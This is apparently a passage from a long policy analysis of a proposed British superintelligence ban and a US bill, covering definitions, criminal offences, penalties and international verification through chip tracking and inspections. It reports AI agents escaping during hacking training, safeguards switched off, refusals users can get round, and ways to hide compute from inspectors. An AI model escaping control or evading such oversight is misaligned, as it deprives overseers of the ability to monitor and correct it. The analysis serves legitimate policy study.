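| American bill: training used 10²⁵ or more operations | Almost certainly yes | Yes, for models of that size |

Section 3 of the British draft is hard to apply to Astra. Astra was released two months after the attack on Hugging Face and is probably not much worse at hacking than the agents behind it. A hostile state could use a strong hacking model to do serious damage while evading the police. Unlike the section on skills, Section 3 does not say that the AI system must act independently, so a prosecutor could argue that a powerful tool used by spies meets the definition. The better reading is probably that the damage must come from the system's own ability to defeat the authorities, but ControlAI should have said so in the draft.

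The draft also leaves unclear whether a group of agents counts as one "system". A single copy of Astra is no threat to the British state, but a swarm of the kind Amodei fears might be. If the law assesses each copy separately, the definition might not cover the swarm, even though the swarm as a whole would meet it.

Safeguards complicate the answer on hacking, because the British test concerns what a system can do and companies train their models to refuse criminal requests. OpenAI could say that Astra will not break into a bank, but a refusal that a determined user can get round does not remove the skill. The July agents were also running with some safeguards switched off.

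The two bills differ most in how they would treat the imaginary laboratory. It could continue much of its work under the British draft, where the outcome depends on who directs the research, but human direction appears to make no difference under the American bill.

### Would the American bill outlaw today's AI?

Del Schlangen made this objection in Reason on 19 November. The American bill bans any system that shows a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six it lists include, according to Roll Call, the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. Having any one of them is enough, and the ban covers developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system, even inside a company.

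Schlangen focused on the first item on the list, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. He cited an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's use in research. He wrote that people could argue about whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but that "automate" has no such qualification. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers by circumventing restrictions, another listed trait. By their description, the bill would ban the systems that leading companies use now.

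Schlangen also objected that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This is his weaker point, because the law already forbids people to keep nerve gas at home, whether or not they have hurt anyone. Tegmark's answer to Ball about hydrogen bombs applies here too.

Some supporters defend the definition by pointing to other laws. Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* attributes to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy the argument that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries experts have to interpret. It adds that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. This is a fair answer to people who find "superintelligence" too vague for a statute, but it doesn't address the objection from Schlangen, who finds the clause on precursors clear enough but complains that it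 covers products in everyday use.

The best reply is that the sponsors want the bill to cover some of what present systems can do. They mentioned hacking and automated research because they thought companies should not build systems with those abilities. Under their summary, the new federal agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, including unauthorised cyberattacks. On that view, OpenAI could offer Astra again once it had removed the prohibited abilities.

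This works tolerably well for weapons design, where a developer can leave the most dangerous material out of the training data, but badly for AI research. The ability to speed up AI research consists largely of programming, mathematics and careful reasoning, which many customers pay for. A developer could not remove it without ruining the model for most other technical work. Schlangen is therefore right about the most important clause. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs, but a general model good enough to help a medical researcher would often be good enough to help an AI researcher too.

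The clause also conflicts with the rest of the bill. Once the pause on advanced AI ended, companies could apply to the new department for a charter to build such systems. If every leading model already has a prohibited trait, the department could license few frontier systems, and the temporary pause would become permanent in practice.

Sanders and Casar could borrow the British approach and ban AI systems that direct AI research without human approval, rather than any system that makes the research faster. The bill's wording may soon matter more than its chances of passing suggest. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" in the next Congress against recursive self-improvement, and thought it might attract Republican support. Asked how that ban would work, he referred to the existing bill. According to Schlangen, the term "recursive self-improvement" appears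 in that bill only once, without a definition.

The British wording would narrow the ban, perhaps too much. If Anthropic's researchers approved each stage of the work METR examined, that wording would allow the work, even though progress had roughly doubled in speed. A ban on autonomy would keep people in charge of the research but would not ensure that they had time to understand it. Legislators who fear the speed itself would need a separate limit, such as the waiting periods Amodei has proposed.

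### What each approach gets wrong

A definition based on *capability* matches what most people mean by superintelligence, but it can miss dangerous specialized systems. A system that surpassed every expert at hacking and virology but was mediocre at everything else would not qualify, because it would not outperform people at most tasks. The definition would, however, include a system that excelled at every task but could only answer questions, with no access to the internet or machinery. Such a system might still be dangerous if people followed all its advice, but it would be easier to contain than an agent.

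Section 3 of the British draft defines superintelligence by its effect, which would catch the specialist but also things that nobody calls superintelligent. The draft counts as AI any system that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify. A swarm of military drones might meet that description and be able to overpower British forces, despite having very little intelligence. The prohibition would bind the Crown, so the Ministry of Defence could not build such a swarm either. The definition also depends on how good the defenders are, so a model could become legal when the police improved their computer security.

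An effect test also poorly fits the gentler loss of control that Hinton expects even from a benevolent superintelligence. If ministers gradually handed their decisions to a system that governed well, the system would have displaced them, but a prosecutor would struggle to show that it had seriously damaged national security.

*Compute* is the easiest test to apply, because a developer can estimate the size of a training run before starting it. The American bill sets its threshold for "advanced" AI at 10²⁵ operations, or ten trillion trillion arithmetic steps. Outside researchers estimated that GPT-4 had passed that level in 2023. The 2025 Senate bill set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, according to Congress Docket. Neither threshold measures what a model can do. A very large model that only forecast the weather would exceed the threshold, while a smaller model that learned from a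 stronger model's answers could be more dangerous and still fall below it. Thresholds also become outdated as training methods improve. The American bill sensibly uses compute to decide which systems to pause and license, and does not treat it as a sign of superintelligence.

One advantage of restricting *research activity* is that evidence of a violation would exist before a superintelligence did. Investigators could check a company's logs to see which experiments an AI system had designed and whether anyone had approved them. But the rule could also restrict routine engineering. Data scientists have long used software that tries many model designs and keeps the best, often without approving each one, and the British draft might cover this if the software did a substantial part of the work. The rule could also miss a superintelligence that human researchers built by designing a better method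 themselves and training a much larger model.

For this reason, the British draft's combination of tests is more promising than section 3 alone. A company could break the law either by automating its research or by making its models much better at hacking or manipulation, so avoiding one would not be enough. But each added test also covers more harmless work, so the draft would need fixed skill thresholds and exemptions for specialised tools before it could work as a criminal law.

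Any list of precursors will also go out of date. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues believed their proposed international agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it immediately, but they conceded that new capabilities or development methods could make it less effective. The British draft would let the home secretary add skills and research objectives, with Parliament's approval each time. That process is slow for a technology that changes by the month, but developers would know what the law was. The American test of whether a characteristic "could lead to" superintelligence might cover a new danger immediately, but a company might not find out that its model was illegal until after training it.

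## How would a ban be enforced inside one country?

A criminal ban on superintelligence has to stop people before they build it, because a conviction afterwards would come too late. Most of the enforcement provisions in the British draft therefore apply to earlier stages of the work. Parliament does not appear to have printed its own version of Sobel's bill, so the best guide to it is still the text that the campaign group ControlAI wrote with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. Several of that text's cross-references are wrong.

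### Intention and recklessness

Section 7 of ControlAI's draft would make it an offence to work intentionally on developing superintelligence or on making its development easier, or to do work with reckless disregard for the risk that it will have either effect. The intentional offence includes any work designed to make an AI system materially better at a precursor skill, such as hacking.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped while learning to exploit a software flaw. Under the law, a company that ran the same training in London, with the aim of making its agents materially better at hacking, would commit an offence before any agent escaped. Section 7 excludes the benefits of the work, a voluntary safety code and a wider research purpose as defences to this intentional offence.

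Under Section 8, a person is reckless if two conditions are met. Their work must carry a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or making it easier to develop. They must also have failed to consider that risk properly, or gone ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have. Somebody who never thought about the risk could be guilty. Since the House of Lords' 2003 ruling in *R v G*, English criminal law has generally treated defendants as reckless only if they were aware of the risk. Parliament can choose a lower standard, and one already applies to gross negligence manslaughter, which carries a life sentence, but ministers would have to justify the choice.

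Two presumptions would help the prosecution. If a company trained a model to write better software and found that it had also become much better at breaking into computers, the court would presume a substantial risk because a listed skill had materially improved. If the company had also skipped a compulsory step in filtering its training data, and the omission was connected with that risk, the omission would be enough to prove recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary.

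At trial, the company could cite extra precautions meant to prevent superintelligence, but not those meant to manage it. A laboratory that spent heavily on containing its models might therefore get no credit for doing so. This is consistent with ControlAI's view that nobody can control a superintelligence, but it gives a company that is unsure whether its work is legal less reason to invest in containment.

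### Compute suppliers, training and automated research

Under Section 12, the home secretary could designate companies that supply compute, starting with those that provide a large share of the national total. Each designated supplier would keep a register of its customers, recording how much capacity they receive and, as far as the supplier knows, what they use it for. It would also regularly tell the government its total capacity and its largest customers' shares. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report a customer it suspected of an offence.

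Like banks, which have similar duties to report money laundering, a supplier may know only what its customer has told it. A customer could describe an illegal training run as drug discovery. A company that uses its own chips would be even harder to monitor. If it were designated, its returns would show how much capacity it had, but section 12 would not require it to record its own projects, because the register covers only the people it supplies.

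Section 13 would require the home secretary to make rules for training. Developers would have to filter their data for material likely to improve a listed skill, avoid rewarding such skills, and watch for related abilities that might carry over. Before making the rules, the home secretary would have to explain to Parliament which danger each precaution addressed and why the rules were no stricter than necessary, and then review that explanation at least every six months. This is a good safeguard against excessive rules, but the precautions would still have drawbacks. For example, a filter that removed descriptions of software flaws would probably make a model worse at fixing them.

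Section 14 makes it a crime to intentionally engage in automated AI research, meaning work that an AI system directs without a person's prior approval. Prosecutors would not have to show that the work had brought superintelligence any closer. The maximum sentence is the same as for building superintelligence, which is very severe for an offence that could depend on whether an engineer approved an experiment before an AI agent started it.

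The act would come into force three months after royal assent, but its rules on precursors would not apply until the home secretary had listed the precursors in regulations. The draft requires these regulations but sets no deadline, so an unenthusiastic government could delay the most practical part of the ban for a long time.

### The penalties

The maximum penalties vary widely between offences:

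| Offence | Individual | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Developing superintelligence, intentionally or recklessly (section 7) | Life imprisonment | The greater of £18 million and 10% of worldwide turnover |
| Deploying or operating superintelligence (section 9) | Life imprisonment | Same |
| Automating AI research (section 14) | Life imprisonment | Same |
| Ignoring the training precautions (section 13) | A fine, with limits left to regulations | Same |
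| Concealing information about compute or training (section 19) | Two years in prison, a fine or both | A fine |
| Defying an inspector, a suspension notice or an emergency direction (section 30) | Two years in prison, a fine or both | A fine |

Suppliers that broke the rules on registers and returns would face a civil penalty instead.

A company with a worldwide turnover of £5 billion in the business year before the offence could be fined up to £500 million, because the maximum is £18 million or 10% of turnover, whichever is greater. If the company continued the offence, the court could add a daily fine of up to 5% of its average daily turnover of about £13.7 million, which is about £685,000 a day. At that rate, 30 days would add roughly £20.5 million and a full year £250 million.

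These fines would deter a start-up much less. The £18 million limit is the higher of the two for any company with a turnover below £180 million. A laboratory with billions of pounds from investors but no sales would therefore face at most £18 million, and 5% of its daily turnover would be zero. Investors who hoped to own the first superintelligence might accept that as a business cost. The threat of life imprisonment would have to deter the laboratory's directors instead.

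The maximum fine also depends on which company prosecutors charge, because the draft refers to the turnover of the "person", not the corporate group. If a research subsidiary with a turnover of £100 million broke the law, its maximum fine would be £18 million even if the group's turnover was £5 billion. Prosecutors would therefore want to charge the parent as well. Section 38 would help them, since it treats a company that directs or materially influences work in Britain as doing that work itself.

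After a conviction for developing, deploying or operating superintelligence, the court would also have to order the forfeiture of relevant models, data, code and hardware, and then their destruction unless investigators needed them. This would cost some companies more than the fine. The draft makes no exception for equipment owned by someone else, so a cloud provider that unknowingly rented chips to an offender could lose them. Courts should at least be able to return ordinary chips to an innocent owner.

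Employees could also be convicted, because anyone who is partly responsible for a company's offence or took part in the work counts as having committed it. To use the defence in section 22, an engineer would have to show that he lacked intent, that he could not reasonably have known what he was contributing to, and that he took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The judge would have to consider his seniority, but only at sentencing.

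### Reports from insiders

Employees may be the best source of evidence, because they know what a training run is for and some of them already support a ban. Section 24 would give them secure, anonymous ways to contact law enforcement and make it a crime to retaliate against them. They would also be immune from prosecution if they acted in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent breaches.

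The immunity has a serious drafting flaw. It covers prosecution "under this Part", meaning Part 4, on enforcement, but the offences of developing superintelligence and automating AI research are in Parts 2 and 3. A court might read the clause broadly, but an engineer deciding whether to report her employer should not have to rely on that.

Section 23 would protect companies that report their own accidents, such as a model unexpectedly becoming much better at hacking, but only if they had taken the prescribed precautions. This condition is fair, but a company that had skipped these precautions would have the most to report and the strongest reason to keep quiet. Anyone who helped the authorities catch another offender could get more lenient treatment, provided they came forward before they were under investigation themselves. Competition authorities use similar offers to break up cartels.

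The act would come into force after three months, but the home secretary would have six months to create both schemes. For up to three months, the new offences would apply while people who reported them had no special protection. ControlAI could avoid this by delaying the offences until the schemes were ready.

### Inspections and orders to stop

Section 25 of the draft allows "challenge inspections" of business premises. An inspector with official authorisation could enter at a reasonable time, copy records and require access to any AI system. The draft does not mention a warrant. Inspectors could test a system without the company watching, and the company could not keep the details of the test. This is sensible, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass.

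Inspectors could visit a designated compute supplier without suspecting an offence, but it is less clear whether they could do the same at a laboratory. The draft allows routine inspections of anyone with "monitoring obligations" under section 13, but that section requires precautions and does not mention monitoring. A laboratory could therefore argue that inspectors need reasonable grounds to suspect an offence.

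A developer might risk obstructing officials, because the maximum prison sentence is two years for obstruction and life for developing superintelligence. But obstruction would arouse suspicion, and the home secretary could then order the work to stop.

The home secretary could issue a suspension notice under section 26 only if they reasonably believed that somebody had broken the law or was likely to, and that continuing the activity created a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. An emergency direction under section 29 would not require any wrongdoing, but the home secretary would need to believe that a system's ability to hack, or another listed skill, was approaching a level that posed a material risk to national security, and that the direction was necessary to reduce that risk.

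An emergency direction could last up to six months. The home secretary could renew it after a review, but would have to give Parliament written reasons. A suspension notice would have no maximum length and require no report to Parliament, even though the recipient may not have broken the law yet. The draft provides no appeal against either order, so companies would have to seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether a minister acted lawfully. A right of appeal to a specialist tribunal would be fairer and probably quicker.

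Section 29 may be the most useful part of the draft. Liam Byrne's committee found that ministers lacked the power to halt a model, and this section would give them something very close to it without requiring proof that anything is superintelligent. It could also form the basis of the narrower national security measures the government was considering in September. Its weakness is that the home secretary has to know about the danger before acting, and even OpenAI was slow to notice what its own agents were doing in July.

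### Work done abroad

Section 38 limits the British offences to activities carried out in the United Kingdom. An activity qualifies if a substantial part of its technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place there.

A laboratory could not escape the ban just by renting foreign chips. If researchers in London designed a model and trained it in a Texas data centre, a substantial part of the technical work would still have happened in Britain. If the company's researchers and chips were all in Texas, the training would be legal under British law, though this is less certain if a London board approved the project and its budget. Courts could consider funding decisions when deciding who controlled the work, but they would still have to decide whether a substantial part of the project had taken place in Britain.

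Most leading developers are based abroad, so the British ban would apply mainly to Google DeepMind's researchers in London, the British offices of American companies and smaller domestic firms. British customers could still buy foreign models with strong precursor skills, because the draft restricts the development of those skills but does not ban a product for having them. A British company might therefore be unable to train a model that its customers could legally buy from an American competitor.

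A British ban would give companies a strong reason to move their research to a country without one. Google could transfer a research team from London to California much more easily than a manufacturer could move a factory. Britain would lose the researchers, and the work would continue elsewhere. The loss might also make it harder for the AI Security Institute to recruit people who understand frontier models.

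Parliament could reduce this problem by extending the offences to British citizens and companies abroad. The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 already does this for people who help to make chemical weapons. A similar clause would stop a British-registered laboratory from directing forbidden work in Texas, and British researchers from moving there to do it. It would not affect American companies with American staff.

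Section 34 of the draft reflects this limit. It requires the government to prepare for a superintelligence built abroad, including plans for the armed forces and for keeping essential services running, and to rehearse those plans every six months. These preparations might help after a smaller AI incident, but they would be little protection against a superintelligence as the draft defines it, because such a system could defeat or evade the authorities. A British ban would have to reduce the danger mainly by leading other governments to adopt their own, as ControlAI intends.

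### The American scheme

The American bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, would have much greater reach because many of the leading companies are American. Besides its permanent ban, it would immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning AI above its compute threshold. As Stan explained, the pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call, developers would have to submit plans before starting development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

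Reviewing plans in advance would address the risk of an AI escaping during training. It would also give companies more certainty than the British draft, which would leave developers to judge for themselves whether their next model was legal. An American developer could discuss its plans with the department first, but the department's approval might not protect it from the separate ban on systems with precursor traits.

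The ban on precursor traits also covers funding, which would make relocation harder. If a laboratory moved to Canada but kept raising money in California, prosecutors could argue that its investors were breaking US law. The laboratory would also have to replace its American data centres and persuade its staff to move. Casar acknowledged, however, that some people in the industry have objected to a compulsory pause without an international agreement. A company in another country could use the pause to catch up without relocating.

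Reason notes that the criminal penalties, of up to 20 years in prison, extend to reckless violations. Gizmodo likened the proposal to the taboo on enriched uranium. The comparison conveys the bill's severity, but a ban on superintelligence would be harder to enforce. Enriching uranium requires specialised plants and material that inspectors can measure, whereas a person can copy a trained model onto a hard drive.

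Copies would be a particular problem with open-weight models. In an essay quoted by Gizmodo, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said the safest approach to superintelligence was to "distribute it widely". If a company released a model with a prohibited trait, everyone who downloaded it could be breaking the law by possessing it. Prosecutors could not pursue them all, so enforcement would depend on preventing the release.

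### The "corporate death penalty"

According to the sponsors' summary, companies would be "subject to the corporate death penalty". MeriTalk explains this as legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. That charter is the document that creates a corporation. The new department would also issue charters, but these would work as licences to build advanced AI. Losing such a licence would end a company's advanced AI business but might not affect its other businesses.

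In the United States, state governments create most corporations. An unrelated bill, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to the Powers of Artificial Persons* (2026), describes creating a corporation as a privilege that the state grants and may withdraw. The federal government did not charter most AI companies, so it could not simply cancel their charters. Congress would need to authorise federal courts to order dissolution, or require states to cooperate, which could raise constitutional objections. Federal courts have broken up companies under antitrust law, although the pieces usually survive as businesses.

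Dissolving a company is a severe punishment, which might make it less likely to be used. Although dissolving a small laboratory is straightforward, dissolving Google's parent company would also close or transfer a search engine, an email service and a large cloud business, and would hurt shareholders and employees who had nothing to do with the offence. A prosecutor might well prefer to overlook a borderline violation. Dissolution also would not remove the technical knowledge behind a dangerous system, because the company's researchers could go to work for its competitors.

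Courts also sometimes make mistakes. In 2002 a jury convicted Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, of obstructing justice, and the firm collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save it. The British fine is easier to adjust to the seriousness of an offence than dissolution, and a company could recover its money after a successful appeal. The sponsors could keep dissolution for deliberate attempts to build superintelligence and use fines for lesser violations.

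### Are the offences too vague?

American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that referred to crimes with "a serious potential risk" of injury, largely because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime. The Court also said laws can usually apply standards such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did.

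The American bill's list of six precursor traits should help it survive a challenge, because a developer can at least test whether its model helps design biological weapons. The phrase "greatly accelerate" is more vulnerable because it gives no figure. A company could also object to any prosecution that relied on what a trait "could lead to", because the jury would have to predict the future of a technology that does not exist.

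British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, but they can declare that it conflicts with the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires the law to define crimes clearly. They also often resolve ambiguities in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The main uncertainty in ControlAI's draft is what counts as a "material improvement" in a skill, since official test scores would not be conclusive.

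Courts already apply flexible standards to AI in civil cases. According to Pinsent Masons, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which examined liability for AI harm under English private law, concluded that professionals such as doctors and architects might be liable if they failed to use reasonable skill and care, and that this standard would change along with the technology. A changing standard is acceptable when the usual result is compensation, but much harder to defend when a person could go to prison for life because expert opinion has changed. A procedure for advance rulings, like those that tax authorities offer, would let British developers find out whether the ban covered a system before they began training it.

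### Ordinary research

Both schemes could obstruct research that makes AI safer. A security company might train a model to find flaws in hospital software so that engineers could fix them. The British draft would make it an offence to deliberately make that model materially better at breaking into computers, even if hospitals benefited. Safety researchers sometimes give a model extra training to find out what a criminal could make it do, and they could be guilty for the same reason.

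The British draft requires the training precautions to be proportionate to the risk, but this does not exempt anyone from section 7. A permit for work on small models in secure conditions would allow much of this research to continue. The home secretary would have to limit these permits carefully, because every frontier company could describe its hacking research as defensive.

In the United States, most university projects would be exempt from the pause because they fall below the compute threshold. The ban on precursor traits would still apply to them, so a small model trained for hacking could be illegal. Some sympathetic organisations hesitated to support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said its sponsors deserved credit but called for "a more measured approach".

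### Who would enforce the ban, and against whom?

The British draft would make the home secretary responsible for enforcing the law and would not create a new regulator. The home secretary could delegate powers to a public authority but would remain responsible for how it used them. The AI Security Institute is the obvious candidate because it already tests frontier models. But companies currently allow these tests voluntarily, and they might be less open with an institute that could help to prosecute them. A separate inspectorate could avoid this problem, though it would have to compete with the institute and AI companies for the same few experts. Inspectors would also need lawyers and investigators, and the draft does not provide a budget for any of them.

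The American department would face a larger version of the same task. The bill ties the pause to the department's staffing, so a president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it quickly by declaring a small department fully staffed and issuing weak rules. Sanders and Casar should replace "fully staffed" with a requirement that a court could verify, such as a minimum number of qualified inspectors and a working review process.

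Governments might also want superintelligence for themselves. The British draft's prohibition and its restrictions on precursors bind the Crown, which includes ministries and the armed forces. The draft does not extend its enforcement powers to the Crown in the same way, and British statutes generally bind the Crown only expressly or by clear implication. A secret military project could therefore be illegal but still closed to inspectors. The home secretary is also responsible for MI5, the domestic intelligence service, and would have to investigate an agency he or she oversees.

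The American summary forbids any "person or entity" from developing superintelligence and mentions no exemption for the Pentagon. Courts usually presume that "person" in a federal statute does not include the government, so the sponsors should name federal agencies. Even then, the new department and the Pentagon would answer to the same president. Dean Ball's fear of a government monopoly would be hard to dismiss if private companies stopped work while a military laboratory continued. An independent inspector who had access to classified projects and reported to the intelligence committees of Congress would be a better check than a department under the president's control. Britain could give its inspectors the same access and have them report to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee.

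## Could anyone verify that a ban was being kept?

If several countries banned superintelligence, each would want its own evidence that the others were complying. Verification means gathering that evidence by methods they all accept. An inspector with access to the Pentagon's secret projects, for example, might reassure Congress but would do little to reassure the Chinese government.

Governments could probably use existing methods to verify a limit on very large training runs, provided their inspectors could get into the data centres. They could not reliably find a small hidden data centre, and it would be even harder to detect a few researchers working on a better way to train AI.

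### Why the proposals start with chips

Progress in frontier AI depends on compute, algorithms and data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Algorithms and data fit on a hard drive, so inspectors would struggle to keep track of them. Electricity is easier to measure but has many other uses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that governments can account for AI chips less intrusively than for anything else. Chips are physical objects, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them for months.

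Very few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the advanced ones. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory they need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a data centre, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed. China is building its own supply chain, so the inspectors would have to work in Chinese factories too.

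Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Researchers measure their size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts around the clock, and one with hundreds of thousands uses as much electricity as a small city.

Compute is only a proxy for danger. Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft agreement, would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Scher and Thiergart (2025) also use training compute in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They would ideally have countries approve AI projects based on evidence of safety, but they think the science is too undeveloped for that.

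### Where to set the limit

The MIRI draft sets four main limits. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total number of FLOPs measures the size of a training run.

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may give a model that predates the agreement more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.
- A training run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list.
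- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility.

Countries would have 120 days to find these groups of chips, register them and move them into declared facilities. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. An international technical body could make exceptions for work it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

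The 16-chip limit follows from the limits on training. Running efficiently, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴. Somebody with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore do some training that needed approval, but would need years to train a banned model.

These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times the permitted maximum. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model and they expected training methods to improve before any agreement took effect.

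Other proposals would allow much larger training runs than MIRI's. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which specify a limit. Plans published in 2025 by Aguirre and by a group led by Miotti would ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's ceiling, and would require licences from 10²⁵ FLOP. The American bill's pause also starts at 10²⁵ FLOP.

A low compute limit leaves more room for error about what is dangerous, but makes cheating much harder to detect. On MIRI's assumptions about efficiency, 100 chips could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about four months, while a 10²⁷ FLOP run would need 100,000 chips to finish in the same time. A government would struggle to hide 100,000 chips, but it could put 100 in a shipping container.

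### What inspectors could do now

The simplest measure is a register in which owners would declare their chips, and officials would check the declarations against manufacturers' sales records. Using public information, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It identified the buildings that house just 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites.

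A government that could demand sales records would do better, but some chips have left the legal market. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Some of the necessary work could begin under existing export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video inspections of data centres as relatively established, along with checks that a buyer's declared use of its chips fits its line of business. Auditing how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer would be new. Using these methods to catch smugglers would let governments find the flaws before a treaty depended on the methods.

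Inspectors could also visit in person. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem, so they leave equipment behind. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines what each of the agency's methods could offer AI inspectors.

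Cameras and seals would show that nobody had removed or replaced a chip, but not what the chips were computing. An operator could use the same chips to answer customers' questions in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon.

A crude solution is to turn the chips off. The MIRI draft would require this whenever inspectors could not establish what a group of chips was doing, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one place. Inspectors could also require slow connections between chips. With the methods used in 2025, training needed chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model did, so slow connections would prevent training but still allow finished models to run.

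At known sites, a ban does not require better technology, but without it people would lose AI services whenever inspectors could not tell permitted work from forbidden work.

Finding unknown sites is harder. Satellite images can show cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100s needs large water-cooled units, which are unusual on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, software that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. This was a single study using public images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

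People may be the best way to find the rest. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work, all of which have precedents and could start quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper listed 287 contributors and Google's Gemini paper listed 1,254, without counting everyone who built and maintained the data centres. Any of these people could report a violation. The MIRI draft would require countries to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

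Nobody knows how well this would work against a government that chose loyal staff and watched them closely. It will work less well as AI takes over more of the research, because a secret project will need fewer people.

If somebody reported a suspicious building, the MIRI draft would allow a "challenge inspection", with access within 24 hours and up to 20 inspections a year in each country. But the agreement's executive council would have to approve each one by consensus. Its first two members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. The draft should at least stop a country from voting on its own case.

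### What still needs years of engineering

Better technology would have to show an inspector what thousands of chips were computing while assuring their owner that the inspector could not copy a model worth billions of dollars. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, examine several ways of doing this.

One way to verify a ban is to build the checks into the chips. A chip could be designed to start only with approved control software, which would keep a signed record of the chip's work. Nvidia and others have developed versions of the necessary security features, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used some in a pilot with Anthropic to test models confidentially.

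But hackers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated such features. Intel reported that people found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after making a chip. Baker and colleagues calculated that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing all 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counted would cost about $600 billion.

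Separate devices would avoid much of that expense, because inspectors could add them to existing data centres. Some would copy a random sample of the data that chips send each other. The most thorough versions would need new hardware, because they would have to reach connections that manufacturers package together with the chip.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler arrangement. A device placed where a data centre connects to the outside world would record the time and a "hash" of everything that went in or out. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, so the device would not have to keep the data itself. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matched these records. Inspectors would then have raw evidence of how the chips had been used, but they would need other tools to decide whether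 that use was legal.

Power meters and other sensors could reveal chips that were being used more heavily than the owner's declarations implied. The sensors are imprecise, so a small project could fall within their margin of error.

Inspectors could also sample the declared work. They would pick random segments of a training run, repeat them on a computer that both sides trusted, and compare the results. This would expose an owner who lied about a declared run, but not one who left a run out of the declaration, so inspectors would need the sensors as well. Researchers do not yet have a complete defence against fabricated training records, and governments would have to build the trusted computers.

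Scher and colleagues rely on an outside estimate that on-chip checks good enough to resist secret cheating by a capable government would take two to five years to develop. Weaker versions might be ready within months. Replacing existing chips with secure ones could then take another four years, although the MIRI team hopes that modifying old chips would take only one or two. The whole process could therefore take three to nine years. As of November 2025, the team knew of no significant progress since the estimate was published in 2024.

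Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin School at the University of Oxford. They still proposed much the same methods, including inspectors, cameras, chip features, network measurements and whistleblowers. Researchers broadly agree on what to build, but someone still has to build most of the technical parts and then try to break them.

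### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory secretly trains a model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, on 10 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. The total is:

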